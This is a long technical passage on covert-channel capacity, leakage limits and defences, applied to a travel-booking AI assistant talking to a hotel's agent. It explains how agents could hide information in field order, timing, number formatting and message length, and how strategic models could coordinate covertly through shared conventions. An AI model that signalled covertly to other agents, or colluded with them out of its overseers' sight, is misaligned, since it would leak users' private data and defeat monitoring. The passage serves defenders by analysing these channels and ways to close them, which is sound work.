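If these receivers pooled what they saw, they would still learn at most 15.9 bits per message, because the hotel's agent already sees everything the others see.

For language-model agents specifically, Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, proposed certified upper bounds on what their messages can leak.

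### What the sender knows

A sender cannot leak more than it knows, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the secret. Leakage therefore has two limits, and the smaller one applies:

I(S;M) ≤ min(H(S), total capacity).

Suppose the secret is whether the trip is for medical treatment and which of sixteen ranges the user's maximum price falls into. This secret contains at most 1 + 4 = 5 bits. Ten messages could carry 159 bits, but they cannot reveal more than 5 bits about these two facts. The capacity limit gives no protection here, because a single message can carry three times as many bits as the secret contains.

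After ten messages, the hotel would still lack an average of at least 97 bits of a randomly chosen 256-bit encryption key. A passport number of nine letters and digits contains up to 46.5 bits, so it would barely fit into three messages.

The entropy of the secret depends on what the receiver already knows. If the hotel believes that one guest in ten travels for treatment, the entropy of that fact is 0.47 bits rather than 1. It is lower because the hotel can already guess fairly well, not because the fact is less sensitive. A defender who does not know what the hotel believes can use the logarithm of the number of possibilities, which is never less than the entropy.

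The assistant also has access to more than the facts that worry the user most. It may remember earlier conversations, or have tools that can look up a calendar or an inbox during the booking. When this adds up to thousands of bits, the channel's capacity is a tighter limit on leakage than the amount of information available, so reducing that capacity reduces how much can leak.

### Signals that take different lengths of time

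Analysts of secure operating systems usually wanted the leakage rate in bits per second. Dividing the bits per signal by the time per signal gives this rate when every signal takes equally long. But a failed request may return sooner than a successful one, and a sender can then leak more bits per second by using the quicker signal more often.

Shannon had solved this problem for the telegraph, where a dash takes longer than a dot. He defined the capacity of a noiseless channel as

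C = lim (log₂ N(T)) / T as T grows without limit,

where N(T) is the number of different sequences of signals that last exactly T units of time.

Suppose there are two signals, which take 1 and 2 units, and that either can follow the other. A sequence lasting t units must end with one of them, so N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2). Starting from one unit, the numbers of sequences are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, each the sum of the two before it. For long sequences N(t) grows like xᵗ, and substituting this into the equation and dividing by xᵗ gives

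x⁻¹ + x⁻² = 1.

The largest root is (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618, and the capacity is its base-2 logarithm, 0.694 bits per unit of time. For signals with durations t₁, t₂ and so on, the capacity is log₂ of the largest root of

x^(−t₁) + x^(−t₂) + … = 1.

The formula assumes that the receiver never misreads a signal and that the sender can use the signals in any order.

A sender who used the two signals equally often would send 1 bit every 1.5 units, or 0.667 bits per unit. To reach 0.694, the sender makes about 62 per cent of its signals short. Each signal then carries slightly less information, 0.96 bits, but takes only 1.38 units on average. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, express this trade-off as the largest achievable ratio of information per signal to average time per signal. They also object to calling capacity "bandwidth", as many covert-channel analysts did, because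 in communications theory bandwidth is a range of frequencies.

Capacity in bits per unit of time is a long-run rate, so multiplying it by the length of a short exchange does not give a strict limit on leakage. With the same two signals, a receiver who watches for two units might see nothing, one short signal, two short signals or one long one. Those four outcomes can carry 2 bits, but multiplying the capacity by two units gives only 1.39. Moskowitz and Kang proposed a separate "small message criterion" because even a channel with zero capacity can leak a short message. For a conversation of ten messages, counting every possible conversation is therefore safer than using a rate.

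### Measuring real operating systems

On a real computer, the time a signal takes often depends on the signal before it. In Secure Xenix, for example, a sender could signal by leaving the table of files in use either full or with space in it, and the receiver checked for space by trying to open a file. Filling the table when it had space took longer than leaving it full.

Shannon also showed how to calculate the capacity of a channel that moves between a finite number of states. Millen applied this method to covert channels in 1989, and the National Computer Security Center recommended it for systems seeking the highest security rating. Two states are enough to model most covert channels, because usually only the last signal matters.

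Call the full table state 0 and the table with space state 1. Let a be the time for a signal that leaves the table full, and d the time for one that leaves space in it. Moving from full to space takes c, and moving back takes b. If N₀(t) and N₁(t) are the numbers of sequences lasting t that begin in each state, then

N₀(t) = N₀(t − a) + N₁(t − c)

N₁(t) = N₀(t − b) + N₁(t − d).

Again assuming that both grow like xᵗ, the equations have a non-zero solution only if

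(1 − x^(−a)) (1 − x^(−d)) = x^(−(b+c)).

The capacity is log₂ of the largest x that satisfies this.

On an IBM PS/2, opening a file took 12 milliseconds, closing one took 0.2, and each switch between the sender and the receiver took 3. Every signal needed two switches. Adding up the operations gives 18 milliseconds for leaving the table full, 18.2 for leaving space, 18.4 for making space and 30 for filling the table. With these times, Millen's method gives a capacity of 47.63 bits per second.

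Tsai and Gligor (1988), in *A bandwidth computation model for covert storage channels and its applications*, had used a simpler formula:

B = b / (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs).

Here b is the number of bits per signal, usually assumed to be 1, and not the time b above. Tr is the average time to read a signal and prepare for the next, Ts is the average time to set it, and Tcs is the time for one switch between programs. For the file table, the total time is 12.1 + 3.05 + 6 = 21.15 milliseconds, which gives a rate of 47.28 bits per second. This is very close to the result of Millen's method. The National Computer Security Center found that the two methods' results differed by at most 20 per cent in Secure Xenix when zeros and ones took similar times to send.

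The simpler formula assumes that the sender uses zeros and ones equally often and that they take equally long. It can substantially underestimate capacity when the times differ. Suppose a hotel's agent returns errors after one second and offers after nine. Averaging the two times gives 1 bit every five seconds, or 0.2 bits per second, but solving x⁻¹ + x⁻⁹ = 1 and taking log₂ x gives about 0.28, which is 39 per cent more. A defender who delays only one kind of reply can make the times unequal, and must then recalculate the capacity using those times.

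Both methods need measurements from a realistic use of the channel. In Unix, about ten to forty system operations could change or view a typical channel variable, and the analyst had to pick the fastest ones that would work. For example, one operation ran faster when it expanded a file than when it shrank one, but only shrinking the file freed the disk space that the receiver was watching. Using the faster time would have overstated the channel's capacity and might have led the defender to slow the system down unnecessarily.

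The National Computer Security Center advised analysts to measure with only the sender and receiver running, to time program switches perhaps a hundred thousand times, and to use the shortest result. It also advised treating synchronisation time as negligible, since an analyst cannot know what the two parties have agreed. These choices all raise the estimate. For agents, the equivalent would be to use the hosted model's fastest reply time rather than its average, since a less busy server could make the channel faster without any change to the protocol.

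### How noise lowers capacity

If the receiver sometimes misreads the signal, counting the possible messages overstates what gets through. If X is what the sender transmits and Y what the receiver observes, the channel's capacity is

C = max I(X;Y) = max [H(X) − H(X|Y)],

where the maximum is over the probabilities of X. Without noise, Y determines X, so H(X|Y) is zero and the capacity of a choice among N signals is again log₂ N.

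Shannon proved that suitable codes can send information at any rate below the channel's capacity, C, with as few errors as desired, and that no code can do so at a rate above C. The codes may have to be long, and the result assumes that the noise follows known probabilities. If the noise affects each signal independently, n signals can carry at most nC bits.

In one of his examples, a sender transmits 1,000 zeros and ones per second and the receiver gets one in a hundred wrong. The rate is not 990 bits per second, because the receiver does not know which ten are wrong. It is 919. More generally, if a two-valued signal arrives wrong with probability e, its capacity is

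C = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e).

This gives a capacity of 0.19 bits per signal if a quarter of the signals are wrong, and 0.03 if 40 per cent are. At 0.03 bits, a sender could still use the channel, but would need roughly 35 signals to convey one bit reliably. Capacity reaches zero only at 50 per cent, when the receiver does no better than guessing at random. For any channel of this kind, capacity is zero only if what the receiver observes is statistically independent of what the sender does.

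Noise is therefore a weak defence against leakage through the assistant's sending time. Suppose half of all messages arrive in their own one-minute slot and half arrive in the next one. The hotel can still tell four of the eight slots apart without error, so the sending time can still carry at least 2 of the 3 bits.

### Other users as a source of noise

On a shared computer, much of the noise comes from other users' programs. *Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) connected Shannon's theory with noninterference by treating the whole computer as a channel. The input is what the sender does between two of the receiver's observations, the output is what the receiver then sees, and other users' activity helps determine the noise. Millen proved that no information flows from the sender to the receiver if the sender does not interfere with the receiver and acts independently of all other users.

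A sender can interfere with a receiver even when the channel between them has zero capacity. Millen's example is a machine with a single switch that each of three users can flip. The receiver can see the switch's position, so the sender interferes with the receiver. But if the third user is equally likely to flip the switch an odd or an even number of times, and the receiver can't tell which, the receiver learns nothing about the sender from its position. If the receiver does know, the channel carries 1 bit per observation. The capacity is 1 − H(q), where q is the probability that the other users flip the switch an even number of times and H(q) is the binary entropy of q.

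So the same machine can have a capacity from zero to 1 bit per observation, depending on its other users. In the booking example, other travellers' requests help hide the effect of the assistant's holds on the number of free rooms. But the receiver may control some of those travellers' agents or see their bookings. A defender should treat other activity as noise only if the receiver can neither predict nor control it.

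The National Computer Security Center advised analysts to ignore noise when calculating a channel's maximum rate. Other programs could reduce the channel's capacity by up to about 75 per cent when the system was busy, but it would run at full speed when the system was quiet.

### Noisy timing and queues

*The Channel Capacity of a Certain Noisy Timing Channel* (Moskowitz and Miller, 1992) studies how random delays affect a timing channel. In its model, the receiver repeatedly asks the computer a question whose answer never changes. The answer takes at least one unit of time if the sender does nothing and at least two if the sender interferes. Competition from other programs adds a random delay. The receiver stops waiting after two units, so it never misreads a long signal but sometimes mistakes a short one for a long one.

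With no random delay, the capacity is the 0.694 bits per unit calculated earlier. It falls as the delay increases, but reaches zero only when the average delay is infinite. In a simpler version, where the receiver always waits two units before asking again, the capacity without random delay is 1 bit per question. If the random delay averages one unit, the receiver misreads 37 per cent of short signals and the capacity is still about 0.44 bits. If the delay averages about nine and a half units, the receiver misreads 90 per cent of them and the capacity is 0.05 bits.

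Moskowitz and Miller cite a proof that for any two-valued channel of this kind, using both signals equally often achieves at least 94 per cent of the capacity per signal. A defender can therefore calculate how much information each signal carries under equal use and divide by 0.94 to get an upper bound on leakage per signal, however often the sender uses each one. This does not work for leakage per unit of time if one signal takes longer than the other.

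Messages between agents often pass through a queue, such as when they wait for a hosted model or a busy web server. *Bits through queues* (Anantharam and Verdú, 1996) calculates how much information the timing of messages can carry through a queue that serves one message at a time. The receiver can observe only the times at which messages leave the queue, and random service times change the spacing they had when they entered.

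For a given average service time, the capacity is lowest when service times are exponentially distributed, meaning that the time a message still needs does not depend on how long the server has already worked on it. Even then, timing alone can carry 1/e nats (about 0.53 bits) per average service time. The sender cannot increase this capacity by learning when earlier messages left the queue.

*Timing Capacity of Queues with Random Arrival* restates the formula behind this result. If messages arrive at an average rate of λ per second and the server can handle μ per second, timing can carry λ log₂(μ/λ) bits per second. This capacity is highest when λ = μ/e, which means the server is busy about 37 per cent of the time.

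Dividing the formula by λ gives log₂(μ/λ) bits per message, which increases as messages become rarer. With a service time of one second and an average of one message per hour, timing could carry about 11.8 bits per message. A one-second delay does little to hide which minute of the hour the assistant chose. Limiting how often an assistant writes therefore reduces the total it can leak through timing, but may increase the amount per message if the assistant can choose when to write.

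The contents of the messages add to this. An earlier conference paper, Anantharam and Verdú's *Bits through queues* (1994), considers a queue that serves μ single-bit messages per second. The link can carry more than μ bits per second because the receiver also learns something from when the bits arrive. An analyst who counts only the contents of messages would miss the information in their timing.

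Deliberately adding delay at the queue does not necessarily close the channel either. In *Robust decoding for timing channels*, Sundaresan and Verdú proved that information can still get through if the server holds messages back for arbitrary lengths of time, as long as the average added delay is limited. If that average equals the normal service time, they prove that half the original rate of 1/e nats per normal service time is still achievable.

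Noise also makes it harder to add up separate channels. Without noise, the sum of their bits is a valid upper bound. With noise, the sum is still valid if the noise in each channel is independent, but it can be too low if the same noise affects several channels. Suppose the network delays every message in a conversation by the same unknown amount. A single arrival time may reveal almost nothing about when the assistant sent the message, but the gap between two arrivals equals the gap between the two sending times. A defender who calculated each message's timing capacity separately and added the results would miss the information in these gaps. Counting 3 bits for every sending time avoids this error because it assumes no noise.

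## Deciding how much leakage is acceptable

A defender who has calculated an upper bound on leakage still has to decide whether it is low enough. The US Department of Defense offered one answer in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which it published in 1983 and adopted as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985.

### The rates in the 1985 criteria

The criteria placed computer systems in four divisions, from D, the lowest, to A. Class B2 was the lowest class that required developers to analyse covert channels. They had to search thoroughly for storage channels and measure or estimate the maximum rate of each. Class B3 extended the search to timing channels. For A1, the highest class, developers also had to use formal methods and justify any known channel that remained.

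These requirements set no maximum rate. The figures come from *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a separate section of the criteria meant to show developers what counts as a "high" rate.

| Rate of the channel | Guidance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | Too fast for a system that calls itself secure | Many computer terminals ran at about this rate |
| Under 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings | Slow channels are often built deep into a design, and reducing them can be costly |
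| Over 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to log the channel's use, wherever possible | Logging need not slow the system, and it lets administrators find and correct serious leaks |

None of the three figures is based on what the secret is. The highest comes from the speed of a common device, on the principle that a secure computer should not leak data as fast as such a device normally outputs it. The same principle applied to a modern internet connection would allow leaks of millions of bits per second. The other two figures reflect what developers could achieve without slowing their systems too much. The National Computer Security Center acknowledged in 1993 that no specific policy justified them.

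### Removing, slowing or auditing a channel

The National Computer Security Center described three ways to handle a known channel. One is to remove the channel by changing the design, for example by giving each security level its own part of the memory so that programs at different levels no longer compete for space. But one part may then sit idle while another is full. Some resources, such as the wiring that connects a computer's processors to its memory, cannot be divided this way.

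Developers can instead slow the channel by adding noise or delay. Some delays barely affect honest users. For example, if a sender signals by filling a table, the system can take longer to return the "table full" error. Ordinary programs rarely get that error, but the receiver has to wait for it repeatedly.

Auditing leaves the channel open and records its use, in the hope that the risk of discovery will deter people. The criteria required systems to be able to keep such records but did not require anyone to turn the feature on. Even with records, an auditor usually cannot tell what got out, or even whether a pattern is information or noise, because a sender can encrypt data before leaking it. Many operations that can carry a signal are also part of ordinary work.

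The Center combined these methods into a policy with two limits, for which the 1985 guideline suggested 0.1 and 1 bit per second. Defenders accept channels below the lower limit and audit storage channels above it. Where possible, they remove any channel above the upper limit or slow it to that limit. In its summary of the guideline, the Center also tells developers to eliminate channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where they can, but the 1985 text calls only for the ability to audit channels above that rate.

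For agents, auditing is easy to set up but weak. The runtime handles every message, so it can log each message's field values, their order and the sending time. But a request that lists the lift first looks the same in the log whether the assistant was signalling a diagnosis or copying the user's word order. An auditor with thousands of logged requests might find that the order varies with the diagnosis, but by then the information has leaked.

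The National Computer Security Center thought the officials who approved a system for a particular site should set its leakage limits, because the right limits depended on how people would use the system. In one of its examples, a system processes up to 10,000 satellite images of farm crops, each of about 2 million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would take about 200 seconds to leak one image and leak less than 0.2 per cent of the images in an hour. The Center considered this threat negligible, because an auditor would probably notice a channel in use for so long. In the other, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in less than 11 minutes, so the Center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, one five-millionth of the rate in the first example.

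The acceptable rate also depends on who can receive the leak. The Center thought 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second might be acceptable on a system that held only Secret and Top Secret data and could not leak anything below the Secret level. Similarly, a leak of the user's diagnosis matters less if the receiver is the insurer paying for the treatment.

A channel's speed does not reliably predict whether anyone will use it. The Center expected some senders to prefer a noisy channel to a noiseless one, because auditors are less likely to correctly identify use of the noisy channel. Auditing only the fastest channels may push senders towards slower ones.

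### How long a secret takes to leak

The same rate can be harmless for one secret and useless as protection for another.

| Secret | Size | At 100 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 0.1 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no diagnosis | 1 bit | 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| An encryption key | 128 bits | 1.3 seconds | 2 minutes | 21 minutes |
| A megabyte of records | 8 million bits | 22 hours | 3 months | 2½ years |

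At the lowest rate in the guideline, the records are fairly safe, the key is safe only if its owner replaces it every few minutes, and the diagnosis is unprotected.

The travel assistant's protocol would easily meet the guideline. If the assistant sends one request in each eight-minute window, it can leak at most 15.9 bits every 480 seconds, or 0.033 bits per second. This is a third of the rate at which the guideline recommends being able to audit. Yet the first request can carry both the diagnosis and the range that contains the user's maximum price.

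### Short messages

Capacity is a long-run rate, and Moskowitz and Kang objected in 1994 that this makes it the wrong measure for short secrets. They imagined a noiseless channel that slows down with use. The first bit takes one unit of time, the second takes two, the third takes four, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the capacity is

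C = lim n / (2ⁿ − 1) = 0 as n grows without limit.

But the receiver gets the first bit after one unit of time and four bits after 15 units, all without error. Another of their channels also has zero capacity, yet it transmits 100 bits perfectly in its first unit of time and only noise afterwards.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994) proposed a small message criterion to use alongside capacity. It specifies the length of the message in bits, the time it takes to leak, and the fidelity with which it arrives. A policy might require, for example, that a hotel be unable to learn one bit about a guest's diagnosis with more than 60 per cent reliability before the booking closes. A system can set stricter limits for more sensitive data, at some loss of performance.

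For agents, the acceptable leakage rate depends on how long the secret stays sensitive. The hotel can exploit the user's maximum price only until the two sides agree on a price, so a leak that takes a week may do no harm. A diagnosis stays sensitive for years, so slowing the leak from one second to one day does not protect the patient.

Moskowitz and Kang did not recommend values for the three numbers. They asked whether a short message stops being a threat below some level of fidelity, but left the question open. To answer it, a defender has to know what the receiver would do with the information.

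### What the information is worth to a receiver

Researchers in quantitative information flow study how much a system reveals about its secrets. In recent years they have increasingly measured a leak by how useful it is to an adversary. Geoffrey Smith argued in 2009 that mutual information, then the usual measure, gives poor guarantees against an adversary who has one chance to guess a secret.

Two programs that each leak an average of 8 bits of a randomly chosen 64-bit key can give an adversary very different chances of guessing it. If one program reveals the whole key one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing, an adversary who sees its output can guess the key with a chance of about one in eight. If the other always reveals the first eight bits, the chance is one in 72 quadrillion.

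Smith therefore measured vulnerability, the probability that the adversary's best single guess is right. For a secret S and a message M, it is

V(S) = max p(x) before the message, and V(S|M) = Σ p(m) max p(x|m) after it,

where each maximum is over the possible secrets x and the sum is over the possible messages m. The leakage in bits is log₂ of V(S|M)/V(S).

One guess at the exact secret is only one kind of attack. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, let the analyst describe others. A gain function g(w, x) gives the adversary's benefit from taking action w when the secret is x. The adversary picks the action with the highest expected benefit, so the value of the secret before any message is

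V_g(S) = max Σ p(x) g(w, x),

where the maximum is over actions w and the sum is over secrets x. After the message, the analyst does the same calculation for each possible message and takes the average. With a suitable g, the adversary can gain from guessing part of a secret, coming close to it, or finding it within three tries.

The choice of gain function can reverse a comparison between two systems. *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues, 2013) compares a program that reveals the whole secret one time in eight with one that always reveals all but the last three bits. An adversary with one guess has about a one in eight chance of learning the secret from either program. An adversary with three guesses does better against the program that hides three bits, because it can try three of the eight remaining possibilities. If wrong guesses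 carry a penalty, the program that sometimes reveals the whole secret is more dangerous, because the adversary knows when it has the secret and can guess only then.

Another of their examples shows why the defender must decide which loss matters. A database holds 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users, and a program reveals one randomly chosen user's password. An adversary who wants the whole database gets 10 of the 10,000 bits. One who wants a particular user's password gets about 1 bit out of 10. But if any password will do, the adversary gets all 10 bits.

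The first and last of these attacks both leak 10 bits, because each multiplies the adversary's chance of success by 1,024. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues) therefore also considers the difference between the chances before and after the leak. This difference is about 0.999 for any one password but negligible for the whole database, because success there remains almost impossible. The difference can also be measured in money, which is often what a defender wants to know.

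### A price for the diagnosis

Suppose one hotel guest in ten is traveling for medical treatment. The hotel can add a $50 surcharge, which patients will pay because they cannot easily stay elsewhere. Other guests will refuse, and the hotel will lose $20 of profit on each of them. Surcharging everyone would lose an average of $13 per guest, so without further information the hotel charges everyone its normal price.

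If each assistant's request reveals whether the guest is a patient, the hotel can surcharge only patients and earn an extra $5 per guest on average. If the signal is right 90 per cent of the time, only half of the guests it marks as patients are patients, and the hotel earns an extra $2.70 per guest. The perfect signal carries 0.47 bits and the noisy one 0.21, so the noisy signal gives the hotel 45 per cent of the information but 54 per cent of the money. A signal that is less than about 78 per cent reliable is worth nothing to the hotel, because acting on it would lose money.

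This is the kind of threshold Moskowitz and Kang were looking for, but it holds only for this hotel and these prices. It also applies to the whole conversation, because an assistant can make a noisy signal more reliable by repeating it.

The hotel's average profit of $5 per guest also understates the harm to the people affected. Nine guests in ten lose nothing, but each patient loses $50, as well as some privacy that the calculation leaves out. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) distinguishes static leakage, which covers everything a system might output, from dynamic leakage, which covers one run. Someone investigating one patient's complaint needs the dynamic figure, while a defender approving a protocol needs the static one. The defender should look at the worst case as well as the average.

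A defender may not know what an adversary wants. In 2012, Alvim and colleagues proved a limit on leakage for that case, which they called the Miracle Theorem. It uses min-capacity, the most that a system can leak to an adversary with one guess, whatever the adversary knew beforehand. Leakage cannot exceed min-capacity under any gain function whose values lie between 0 and 1. A one-bit message can therefore at most double the adversary's gain, and one of the travel assistant's requests can multiply it by at most 61,440, the same limit given earlier for guessing.

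Doubling the adversary's chance of success is harmless if that chance was one in a billion, as it might be for guessing a key, but it guarantees success if the adversary already had a 50% chance of guessing a diagnosis. The theorem also does not apply directly when a mistake costs the adversary money. The signal raised the surcharge's value to the hotel from $0 to $5, and that increase can't be expressed as a multiple of the original value.

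### The strategic confinement argument

In June 2026, Schroeder de Witt argued that limiting leakage need not limit harm when the sender and receiver are strategic agents, meaning agents that can reason about what to send and how to interpret it. A defender who infers a small harm from a small leak assumes that the sender will not use its few bits to send the most damaging fact. Schroeder de Witt considers this assumption safe for an ordinary program, because nothing would lead it to leak a customer's credit score rather than some arbitrary fragment of the record, but an agent can work out which fact would do the most damage.

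The receiver also has to know which question the signal answers. Explaining this in the message would take far more capacity than the answer, but the agents may not need to. People who cannot communicate often settle on the same choice because it stands out, and economists call such a choice a Schelling point. A hotel obviously wants to know how much a guest would pay, so an assistant and a hotel's agent might both take a signal to be about that. The channel then only has to carry the answer, which may be a single bit.

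Agents can use a covert channel not only to share knowledge but also to choose which of several plans to carry out together. Game theorists have known since Robert Aumann's work in 1974 that a few bits can be enough for this. The damage then depends on what the agents can do, which the channel's capacity does not measure.

Schroeder de Witt expects the problem to affect language-model agents in particular, because nobody can fully specify their behavior and they may learn conventions outsiders cannot predict. The note cites early evidence that language models tend to settle on the same obvious choices in coordination games. It reports no experiment of its own, and none of the evidence it cites measures how much harm agents do as a defender lowers the channel capacity between them.

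According to the note, a defender can still infer limited harm from limited leakage by establishing any one of three conditions:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver do not share enough knowledge to single out a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact.

It is hard to show that a language model is not strategic, and showing this may not be enough, because prompt injection or carelessness can also lead an assistant to reveal the most damaging fact.

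Showing that the agents lack shared knowledge is no easier, because they may run on the same model or on models trained on much the same text. Some facts also stand out without any special convention, such as the user's maximum price in a negotiation.

The condition on capacity is the only one a defender can check by calculation. It works well when harm depends on a large amount of data, such as a megabyte of records. But for a small secret, keeping capacity below the secret's entropy is not enough. In the hotel example, a two-valued signal that is right 85 per cent of the time has a capacity of 0.39 bits, below the diagnosis's entropy of 0.47 bits, but the hotel can still use it to earn an extra $1.55 per guest. Elsewhere, Schroeder de Witt's note sets a stricter and better standard, that the channel should carry almost no information about the harmful fact.

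The condition also becomes harder to meet as the fact becomes rarer. If one guest in a thousand has an illness, the entropy of whether a given guest has it is only 0.011 bits. The defender would have to keep the channel's total capacity over the conversation well below that, which in practice means removing the channel.

### How much of the argument is new

Much of this was familiar to analysts of secure operating systems, who assumed that a Trojan horse was operating the channel. Whoever writes a Trojan horse can decide in advance to steal a key rather than a random part of a file. The 1993 guide lowered its limit from 0.1 to 0.002 bits per second because of small, valuable secrets like this. So the claim that classical confinement relied on senders not picking the most damaging fact is too strong, at least for that tradition.

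Research on quantitative information flow had also gone beyond counting leaked bits. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* covers an adversary who wants to know only some property of a secret, such as whether a patient has a certain illness. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* takes the worst case over every function of the secret that an adversary might try to guess. *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* shows how to calculate the best strategy for an attacker who chooses each step based on what they have already learned.

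Schroeder de Witt anticipates two such objections. One is that the agents are merely compressing their message, using their shared knowledge as the codebook. Schroeder de Witt accepts this description and agrees that classical confinement already allowed for any code, but argues that the important difference is that the agents choose what to keep according to the damage it will do.

The other objection is that quantitative information flow already weights leakage by its use. The note replies that an analyst using those methods has to specify the adversary's goals from outside, whereas strategic agents can choose the most harmful fact themselves, using shared knowledge that the analyst lacks. The note claims only to change what people should conclude from a confinement guarantee, not to have discovered a new kind of communication.

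This reply is only partly convincing. An analyst who takes the worst case over every function of the secret does not need to predict which one the agents will choose, and the Miracle Theorem holds for every gain function within its scope. But these results limit only the factor by which an adversary's gain can grow, not its absolute size, so for small secrets they support the note's conclusion.

The bigger change is that an attack may need less preparation. A programmer writing a Trojan horse had to know roughly what data it would find and build a receiver that could interpret the signal. Capable agents might recognize useful data and work out how to interpret the signal during a conversation, even when nobody had foreseen the data. If so, a defender can no longer rely on a list of the secrets an attacker is likely to want. The note leaves open whether today's agents do this reliably through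 a restricted protocol.

### Setting limits for the travel assistant

No single limit in bits can suit all the information the assistant holds. Suppose it has a 128-bit key to the user's calendar. Ten requests could leak the whole key to the hotel, but two could leak at most 31.8 bits, so the hotel would still be missing at least 96 bits on average. A limit of two requests per key would therefore protect the calendar, as long as the user replaces the key before the next booking.

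The same limit does not protect the diagnosis, because a single request can hold it many times over. The defender has to keep the diagnosis from the assistant while it makes the booking, or ensure that nothing the hotel sees depends on it. If the user needs a room near the lift, she can choose to tell the hotel herself.

The price band has to reveal part of the user's maximum price, but the defender can also make that information less useful. If the hotel must commit to its prices before it receives the request, it can't use her exact maximum to charge her more. Schroeder de Witt recommends this general approach of designing systems to limit the harm even if some information gets through.

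## Limiting values, order and length

The easiest choices to take away from a sender are those that don't affect the task. Network engineers had a method for removing them by 2001.

### Normalising network traffic

An intrusion detection system watches network traffic for signs of an attack. It can miss one if it interprets the traffic differently from the computer that receives it. For example, a sender may transmit two copies of a piece of data with different contents, and some computers keep the first copy while others keep the second. *Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) proposed a traffic normaliser, a device that rewrites traffic in transit so that it has only one interpretation. In this example, it would replace the contents of the second copy with those of the first.

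Normalisation means rewriting each message into one standard form to remove choices that have no meaning for the task. Handley and colleagues went through the protocol headers field by field and found more than 70 possible rewrites. Their main aim was to stop attackers from hiding from the monitor, but they pointed out that a site can also normalise its outgoing traffic to avoid leaking information about its own computers.

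Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, applied the idea to covert channels. An active warden alters messages in transit enough to destroy hidden signals, but keeps the detail users need, which the paper calls the minimal requisite fidelity. For a photograph, this depends on what people can see, so a warden can add noise that viewers will not notice. Noise could break a network protocol, because its fields have strict meanings, but those meanings also let the warden work out from the specification which variations the receiver does not need. Fisk and colleagues conclude that a warden can completely eliminate certain covert channels. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory preferred wardens to detection because the damage may be done by the time anyone reacts to a detected leak.

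Some rewrites also remove features that people use. Every internet packet carries a counter that limits how many devices may forward it. A normaliser can set this counter to a high value without harming most traffic, but this breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that depends on low values. Handley and colleagues thought engineers often underestimated this kind of loss. Xing, Kang and Chen observed in *NetWarden* that existing defences against network covert channels all reduced performance.

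Handley and colleagues also warned that a normaliser can do little if attackers control the computers at both ends of a connection. The two computers can hide signals in content that the normaliser has to let through. An assistant and a hotel's agent that both want to communicate covertly can do the same, because normalisation cannot remove a choice that the booking needs.

### One form for each meaning

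Two messages are equivalent if the hotel should treat them in the same way. A normaliser replaces each message the assistant writes with a fixed representative of its group of equivalent messages. The capacity is then the logarithm of the number of groups. The travel assistant's 61,440 possible messages fall into 512 groups of 120, and the messages in each group differ only in the order of the amenities. Fixing that order therefore lowers the limit from 15.9 bits per message to 9, with 6 from the fields and 3 from the sending time.

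Any fixed order, such as alphabetical, will do. A random order chosen by ordinary software would also stop the assistant from signalling through the order, but a fixed one is easier to check, because the defender can give the runtime the same request in all 120 orders and confirm that it sends the same message every time.

Sorting a list removes the information carried by its order, but not the information carried by the choice of items. If the assistant could name any selection of the five amenities in any order, it could send 326 different lists, which carry 8.3 bits. Sorting would reduce these to 32, which still carry 5 bits. If the order shows the user's priorities and the hotel needs to know them, the defender has to count the order as content.

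The same value can also be written in several ways. In JSON, the text format that both agent protocols commonly use, a sender can write the number 200 as 200.0 or 2e2, reorder the fields, or add spaces between them. All these versions can pass the same schema, so a sender can use the choice between them to carry hidden information if the runtime checks the model's text and forwards it unchanged. The runtime can prevent this by reading the values, discarding the text and writing a new message. It should also generate any reference numbers itself, and rebuild the text copy that a Model Context Protocol server may send alongside its structured data.

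Coarser numbers remove real detail, so they interfere more with the task. A price limit in whole dollars from $1 to $1,000 can carry 10 bits. Steps of $50 reduce this to 4.3 bits, and four bands reduce it to 2. But with bands $250 wide, the hotel may offer the user a room that costs over $200 more than she is willing to pay, and the assistant then has to ask again. Each further request can carry another 9 bits. A narrower field can therefore increase the total leakage, so defenders should compare leakage over whole bookings.

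Standard lengths matter mainly against people on the network who see only encrypted traffic, since they can still observe the length of each request. If requests vary from 300 to 800 bytes, their 501 possible lengths can carry about 9 bits per request. Padding every request to 800 bytes removes this channel, and padding each to one of two sizes leaves at most 1 bit per request. The runtime has to add the padding, because the model could hide information in any padding it wrote itself.

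A sender that finds one variation blocked can switch to another. *Adaptive Warden Strategy for Countering Network Covert Storage Channels* (Chourib, Wendzel and Mazurczyk, 2021) describes wardens with fixed rules as less effective against parties that adapt than wardens that change their rules, and proposes a warden that chooses its rules according to the traffic it observes. A booking request is short enough for the runtime to apply every rule to every message, so the defender has less need to choose among them. It matters more that the rules cover every row in the matrix of potential channels.

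### Two firewalls around an assistant

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, restrict what an assistant reads from outside agents as well as what it knows about its user. One of their filters, the Language Converter Firewall, handles each incoming message in three steps:

- A language model reads the message and copies its content into a list of permitted fields, such as the price per night or the star rating.
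- An ordinary program checks each field. It compares listed values with the list, checks the types of numbers and dates, and removes anything the protocol does not permit.
- The program replaces names, which no list could cover, with labels such as "hotel_1". It puts the real names back when the assistant replies.

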